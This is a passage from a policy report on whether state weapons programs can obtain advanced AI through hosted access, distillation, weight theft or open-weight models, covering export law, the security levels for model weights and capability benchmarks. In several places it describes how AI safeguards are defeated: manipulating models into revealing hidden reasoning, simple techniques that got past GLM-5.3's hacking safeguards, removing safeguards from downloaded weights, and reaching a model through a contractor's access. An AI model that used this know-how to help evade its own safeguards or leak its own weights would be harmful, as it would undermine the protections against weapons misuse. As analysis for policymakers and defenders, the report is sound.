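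The House and Senate versions differ on whether they could cover prompts to a hosted model. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate any foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That could include prompts to a model, if the model is itself an item subject to the EAR. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. It covers only governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only items on the Commerce Control List that they reach through rented cloud infrastructure. One of its examples of a serious risk is training a model that makes it much easier to design or acquire weapons of mass destruction. It would almost certainly not cover a scientist who put questions to someone else's finished model.

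In its November 2026 rule on data centers, BIS didn't have to argue that remote access to chips is an export, because the license covers the shipment of the chip, which plainly is one. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without overturning it. The rule offers no similar solution for a model that runs in the United States, because nothing has to be shipped.

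### Stopping one state's users without stopping everyone

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, for example, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it back into a computer abroad. A hosted model is easier to control than PGP was, because the provider keeps the only copy. Anthropic stopped all use of two models in one evening, but it couldn't block only foreign nationals.

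Nationality was a poor criterion for this purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality. Even perfect checks would miss a front company staffed by Americans or green-card holders, and would exclude an Iranian student in Toronto who has nothing to do with any weapons program.

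Anthropic already tried to refuse users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies controlled from there. An order limited to those customers would therefore not have forced a worldwide shutdown, and would have changed little at Anthropic beyond adding legal penalties to a company policy. It would have mattered more at OpenAI and Google, which sell to some Chinese-owned companies outside China. But the letter bound only Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A weapons program that lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have switched to one of those models the same evening.

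Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before releasing a model. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement for this cooperation, which lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. On the day of the second letter, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of trusted partners first. These arrangements can delay a model's release or limit its first users, but they don't help a provider identify one state's scientists once the model is on general sale.

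The Entity List is more precise, because BIS can name a particular institute on it. The bureau added nobody to the list between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. A listing might not stop an institute from using a hosted model, because it restricts items, and under the three opinions remote use doesn't involve an item. If Congress extended the list to remote access, BIS could use it to shut out a known weapons institute without affecting anybody else. An institute that BIS had not identified, or one that bought access through a front, would still get access.

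## Can a state copy or steal a model it may not use?

A government that can't get an account for a closed model, or doesn't want its scientists to depend on one, can try to copy some of the model's abilities by distillation or steal its weights. American developers and security agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling US models on a very large scale. There is no public case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. A weapons program probably wouldn't distill or steal a model itself, because it can download models from companies that appear to have already distilled US ones.

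### How distillation works

The copier starts with its own model, usually one already trained on a great deal of text. It sends many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and records the answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to give similar answers to the same questions. The teacher's weights never leave the provider. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

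DeepSeek published a legitimate example in January 2025. It used about 800,000 recorded answers, most of them with worked reasoning, to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, the model solved 47%. The reasoning steps are valuable because they show the smaller model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. American companies therefore hide most of their models' reasoning, and copiers try to extract it.

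A student improves most on questions like those in its training set. If the copier records 100,000 answers about contract law and none about ship design, the student will get much better at contract law. It will know little more about ships, though it may reason about them more carefully. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that human raters found open models trained on ChatGPT's answers about as good as ChatGPT. But the students had learned its style better than its knowledge, and they closed little or none of the gap on tests of subjects that the recorded answers barely covered. Those students were small by today's standards, and copying long chains of reasoning seems to transfer more.

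### The accusations against Chinese developers

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the public accusations to January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed numbers, counting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report described further campaigns.

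| Company | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Fraudulent accounts reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | No figure |
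| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 |
| SenseTime | None reported | No figure | No figure |

The two companies without a September figure collected at least some of their material indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to harvest customers' conversations.

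Anthropic's count for Alibaba rose quickly. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Either the campaign grew sharply after June 5, or Anthropic had at first missed much of it.

Other accusers have given less evidence. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July, manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning without breaking into any database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

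The US government's accusations go further than the companies'. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers, says the Chinese government probably knew, and calls distillation the core of the developers' strategy. But some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though they were released in August and September 2025. R1, one of the models DeepSeek allegedly trained this way, came out before both, in January 2025. Later versions of R1 might explain part of the discrepancy.

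The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its web training text would have included some AI-written material. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months after the article appeared. Beijing may take distillation more seriously when Chinese companies are the victims. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), China's commerce ministry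 has discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

Hardly any of the evidence is independent, since only the providers hold the logs. Anthropic also has an interest, because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it supports. Still, some of its evidence is quite specific. Request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These companies therefore probably collected American models' answers in bulk. How much their own models gained from those answers is much less certain, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them.

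### Can a copier get abilities that safeguards withhold?

A model trained on Claude's answers should be weaker on subjects that Anthropic's filters block, because a refusal gives the copier nothing useful to record. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test AI models, found it far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, although it does well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Claude's filters kept material on exploiting flaws out of Moonshot's training data. That is plausible, but a generally weaker model would also fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks, whatever its training data.

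Filters protect an ability less well when it depends on general reasoning. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the recorded exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no measurements of the size of this effect. The teacher's safeguards also don't carry over to the student.

Someone copying a model can also switch to the provider with the weakest filters. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's top model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Ruberry reported that in late September, Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Some of that ability may have come from Zhipu's own training,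 since a model can improve by repeatedly attacking a practice system while a computer checks whether each attack worked. Models learn biology more slowly this way because many biological questions need a laboratory experiment to settle.

Much of a weapons program's everyday work is coding and data analysis. Providers don't withhold these capabilities, and distillers have targeted them most, so the blocked subjects matter less to such a program than they seem to.

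### What a thief would have to take

Stealing the weights would give a state the whole model, including anything its safeguards block. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, copying the weights would take about four and a half hours. If the data center's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, and the owner would have far longer to notice.

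The thief also needs enough AI chips to run the model and a copy of its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees know. A later RAND report makes a similar point about training methods, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A state that learned those methods would still have to pay for its own training run.

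### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and sets out five levels of protection, based partly on interviews with security and AI experts. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
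| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that limits copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except for those in use by customers; eight independent layers |

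The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mostly in how high a priority the operation is for the attacking state. RAND thinks the leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. A government might not use one of that handful to get a weapons institute a better assistant, but it probably would use one to catch up in AI.

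RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that no company could protect an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state with standard products and practices. This is a problem for AI companies, which serve their customers over the internet. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

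### How secure are the leading companies?

No leading developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its security level. *Security*, a security specialist's talk for the research group FAR.AI, notes that the companies' levels are not public and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines. An older forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of the companies at SL2 or SL3.

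The companies' policies don't suggest that they can stop a determined state. In 2025, Anthropic said its security should stop most attackers but excluded state programs that specifically target the company. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of company policies from that period, found that only Anthropic aimed to protect future models against states and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4.

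In 2026, security experts, AI companies and government partners produced the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for the highest security level. The project aims to reach that level in 2028 or 2029, so its members evidently think no one has reached it yet. The project's *Threat Model* describes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

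### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024 through a customer with early access. Both leaks came from people who already had the weights, and no state is known to have been involved.

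Other incidents exposed sensitive information or access to a model, but not the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and an unauthorised group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. The group could use the model but didn't obtain a copy. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

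The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that held stolen weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on an isolated network.

### Which would suit a weapons program?

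Distillation is much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch. If each answer runs to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the provider charges $25 per million, a set of 800,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek's, would cost about $40,000. Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $7.6 million. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The copier also has to pay for a decent starting model, engineers and training hardware, and can expect the work to take weeks or months.

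Theft could cost an intelligence service almost nothing extra if it already has the tools and people, or a great deal if it has to acquire them. It could take years, and could fail. If it succeeded, the state would have the full model at once, but would have to steal again to get the next version.

Distillation is easy to notice because it takes so many requests, but it needn't reveal a weapons program. A state can train its own model on answers about code and mathematics, and its scientists can later ask that model their sensitive questions on their own machines. To the provider, the state would look like another AI company. Theft can stay hidden for longer, but if discovered it would bring a serious diplomatic response, whereas distillation might lead only to the closure of a few thousand accounts.

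China could plausibly both copy and steal an American model, although a Chinese program has less need to, since it can use domestic models. Russia has the hackers to attempt theft. So does North Korea, which allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, but it would struggle to find enough chips to run what it stole. Iran is probably the least likely of the four to succeed. Russia, North Korea and Iran all lack an AI industry that could copy an American model on Alibaba's scale, but they can get much of the benefit by waiting for a Chinese developer to publish a model that has already learned from one.

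## Are open-weight models good enough for state weapons work?

A downloaded model is probably already good enough for most of a weapons program's everyday work. The best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models did three to eight months earlier. It is much less certain whether they can help experts with the hardest scientific problems, because there is very little public research on how much any model helps experts.

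### How to measure a gap in months

The capability gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To measure it, testers give many models the same tasks, combine each model's results into one score, and find the first closed model that scored as high as the best open-weight model. The gap is the time since that closed model came out.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and published the results in May. Its comparison over time used 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

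The scoring method comes from exam statistics. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five subjects equally.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a hard task, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance. On an easy task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 99% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99.9% chance. The lead can therefore matter a great deal for a research problem but be irrelevant for a translation.

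A single score also hides large differences between subjects:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
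| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

In science and mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. It was far behind in the other three subjects. The results differ between subjects partly because the top models answer nearly all the questions on some science and mathematics tests, so a stronger model can't score much higher. Developers can also tune a model to public tests, but PortBench is not public, and few outsiders can have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government that would like a long American lead, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

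Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects similar tuning in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and thinks open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek show the same unevenness, which distillation could also cause.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models released over several years, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. An old test that every new model passes can't show any gap between them.

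The measured gap also depends on the date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a general index and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka counted only models on public sale, and companies may have had stronger ones in-house earlier.

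### The gap in 2026

GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when Zhipu released it in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

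A model may have every skill it needs and still lose track of such a long task. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for that reason or because a particular step was too hard. It also puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has few of them. For a weapons program, the difference between short and long tasks matters more than the hacking. A program that wants answers to separate questions loses less by using an open-weight model than one that wants the model to carry out a whole software project.

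*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the test's 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choice, which the most capable US models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

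That assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Kimi K3's overall score is based only on the 41 browser flaws, so it is much less certain than the other models' scores.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has since become the strongest open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. They work with Anthropic, but outside tests also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the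 security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a somewhat larger gap than the five months suggested by the comparison with Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 |
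| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General index | 2 at release, 3 in December |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General index | About 6 |

Older estimates of the gap are mostly higher. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives 4 to 8 months. The gap has probably narrowed since 2024. The table is weak evidence that it narrowed further during 2026, because the lowest figures come from a different index. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index, so the smallest gap currently depends on one Chinese company.

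### Biology and chemistry

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. In biology and chemistry, there appears to be no public estimate of the gap in months. A few tests measure what open-weight models know, and even fewer measure what people can do with them.

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. Its researchers trained the model further to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that this version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The retrained model might have added slightly to what other open-weight models could already do.

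This design suits the study of a state program, because a state also has engineers who can retrain a model. But stronger open-weight models have come out since, and few of their developers have published a similar study.

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the widest recent comparison. Reflection, a US company, tested its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on a public chemistry test and several biology tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Three of the biology tests use questions with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones.

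| Test | Questions | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, including troubleshooting | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems with written answers | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Chemistry related to weapons, multiple choice | 408 | No figure; guessing gives 25% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) |

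All 13 models beat the experts on molecular biology and human pathogens. However, answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than finding out what went wrong in a real laboratory, where nobody supplies a list of possible explanations. The chemistry test also leaves out information its writers considered too sensitive, which may be what a weapons program lacks most.

Reflection included no closed models, so it doesn't show how far the open ones lag behind them. Closed models beat the experts too. SecureBio (2026) found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the human scores on its question tests. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry. When both kinds of model outscore the experts, these tests provide little evidence of which would be more useful to an expert.

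Reflection also tested whether models could carry out a multi-step task. Each model had to use ordinary software tools to divide ten long DNA sequences into pieces that a laboratory could order and join together. Three models succeeded in every attempt. Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts, but solved each sequence at least once in three tries. Ten sequences are a small sample, and nobody made the DNA.

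A small trial with people showed much less ability. Twenty participants with no scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert gave nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users a score of zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, compared with 0.4 for the Beam group, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

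Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A study of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion, especially since one participant did far better than the rest and there was no comparison group without AI.

Developers use such results mainly to show that a new model adds little to what available models can already do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) argues that its open coding model is safe to release because it performs no better than similar open models on biology and chemistry tests. Reflection makes the same argument about Beam. The argument may be fair for a single release, but it doesn't show whether the models already available are good enough for a weapons program.

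Developers publish many of the best biological design tools, so there is often no gap between open and closed ones. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in their highest category of misuse risk. Eight of those 13 were fully open. Epoch AI found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological models. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo, a family of open models, to design whole genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

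### Safeguards on downloaded weights

Many open-weight models will answer dangerous questions without modification. Reflection tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests, and ten of the models refused at most 35.9% of them. Beam refused 64.6%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than US models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse for hacking in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

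Even a high refusal rate would be a minor obstacle for a state, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. In biology, a state may therefore get more from an open-weight model than from a stronger closed model with filters. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how effective they will be.

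### Have open-weight models reached the level that worried the companies?

AI companies' risk thresholds roughly indicate when a model might be good enough to matter for weapons work. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards and security. Its policy required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August.

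Open-weight models have since matched that level in general ability. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5. They have probably matched it in virology too. In April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the original version of SecureBio's virology test, where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on a later version without images, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Open-weight models may also be close to the much more recent Claude Fable 5, whose skill in biology led Anthropic to divert many requests to a weaker model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, but a general index is a poor guide to biology, so this doesn't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same skill. If it does, weapons programs can already get that skill by downloading the model.

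A company that acts as a precaution has not shown that its model gives anyone real help. The best public test of whether models do is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and the internet and the others with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

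The models may still have helped in the trial. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the combined estimate was a success rate about 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. Models seem to help beginners much more with finding answers than with laboratory work.

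The trial by Hong and colleagues provides little evidence about whether AI helps expert teams. Almost all participants failed, with or without AI, probably because beginners can't acquire practical skill in a few weeks. A state laboratory already has people with that skill, and they would complete the same tasks without a model. A model might still help them choose better experiments, find the cause of a failure sooner or analyse data faster. To detect such gains, a trial would have to give professional teams the same difficult project with and without AI and measure how long they took. Experts might also waste more time than novices checking suggestions they didn't need.

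One industry experiment suggests that the gains can be large. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported that changes proposed by GPT-5 had made a standard laboratory method 79 times as efficient, with human scientists running the experiments. The work used a harmless system, covered one method and came from a company that sells the model. The result is still relevant to open-weight models because DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equalled GPT-5 in CAISI's tests four months later.

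Anthropic's 2025 policy set a separate, higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 had not reached it. An open-weight model that matches Claude Opus 4 has therefore reached the level at which Anthropic worried about novices, but it is unknown whether any open-weight model has reached the threshold for state programs.

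### Does the remaining gap matter?

One view is that a model only has to be good enough for the task. If a weapons program needs simulation software and an open-weight model can write it, a closed model that writes it more elegantly adds almost nothing. Once open-weight models reach the level a task requires, it no longer matters for that task how far ahead closed models are.

The opposing view is that experts gain only from the best models. A virologist already knows the standard methods, but might need a model that can solve a problem the whole laboratory has failed to solve. Open-weight models are weakest on such problems. In the Chrome test, for example, Kimi K3 failed completely at what the best US models achieved about half the time.

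The published cases of misuse mostly support the view that weapons work doesn't require the best models. Most of the scientists and engineers whom Anthropic caught wanted routine help, and the researcher working on bird flu managed with the company's weakest class of models. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. But the experts in the misuse cases were using the models available at the time, and they may ask for more as models improve.

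A program can also make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. In the earlier example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 10% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 would solve 61% of the time. If its attempts are independent, ten would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra attempts would also be cheap, since AISI estimates that a long hacking run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, these are list prices for hosted models, and a program that runs its own model has to buy and maintain the hardware.

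Repeated attempts work only if someone can tell which answer is right. A computer can check code in seconds, so a weapons program can tolerate many wrong answers. In biology, checking a suggestion may take weeks of laboratory work, so a model that is right the first time is far more useful. The gap between open-weight and frontier models therefore matters least for software and most for experimental science.

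A few months also matter little over the life of a weapons program. A gap of four to eight months is 3% to 7% of a ten-year program. As long as the gap stays constant, a program that uses open-weight models can do everything that a program with the best closed model does, with a delay no longer than the gap. The delay would usually be shorter, because the program keeps working while it waits for better models.

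Suppose a program has ten years of work ahead, and a model would let it work 25% faster. If it gets the model immediately, it finishes in 96 months. If it has to wait eight months for an open-weight version, it finishes in 97.6 months, about seven weeks later.

The gap matters more when the work is short or the program has a rival. For a team that has to solve one problem within six months, an eight-month wait is the same as having no access. AISI values the gap because it gives defenders with the best closed models time to prepare before others get the same abilities. Its argument is about hacking but could also apply to vaccines and detection. A weapons program that is always a few months behind can make steady progress and still find its enemies prepared for what it produces.

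The delay could also become much longer if Moonshot, Zhipu and the other leading developers stopped publishing their best weights. A program would keep the weights it had already downloaded but would fall further behind every month.

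## Can governments slow the spread of capable open-weight models?

Governments could slow the release of future open-weight models, but they can't recall models that developers have already published. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so the pace of release depends more on China's government than on the US government. In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls that cover such models, although the draft would allow nearly all open releases.

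Once a model is public, its developer can't control who uses it. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot on Llama 2, an open model from the US company Meta. Meta's license forbids military use, but the company could only call the project unauthorised. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had warned that rival states could use open models in this way. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter defending open weights, also accepts that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

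### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software or technology counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a website. The EAR, including their end-use controls on items, then no longer apply to it. An American developer needs a license to knowingly send closed weights to a biological weapons laboratory, but not to publish them on a website where the laboratory can download them. An American engineer would still be restricted from knowingly setting up the downloaded model for the laboratory, because that would be providing a service.

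The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exemption. Its control on model weights excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding notes, so a company could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights.

The exemption rests partly on an argument about free speech. Requiring a license to publish forces people to get the government's permission before they speak, which American courts call a prior restraint and rarely allow. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein used this argument to challenge the export licensing of encryption source code, and he won in a federal appeals court in 1999. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

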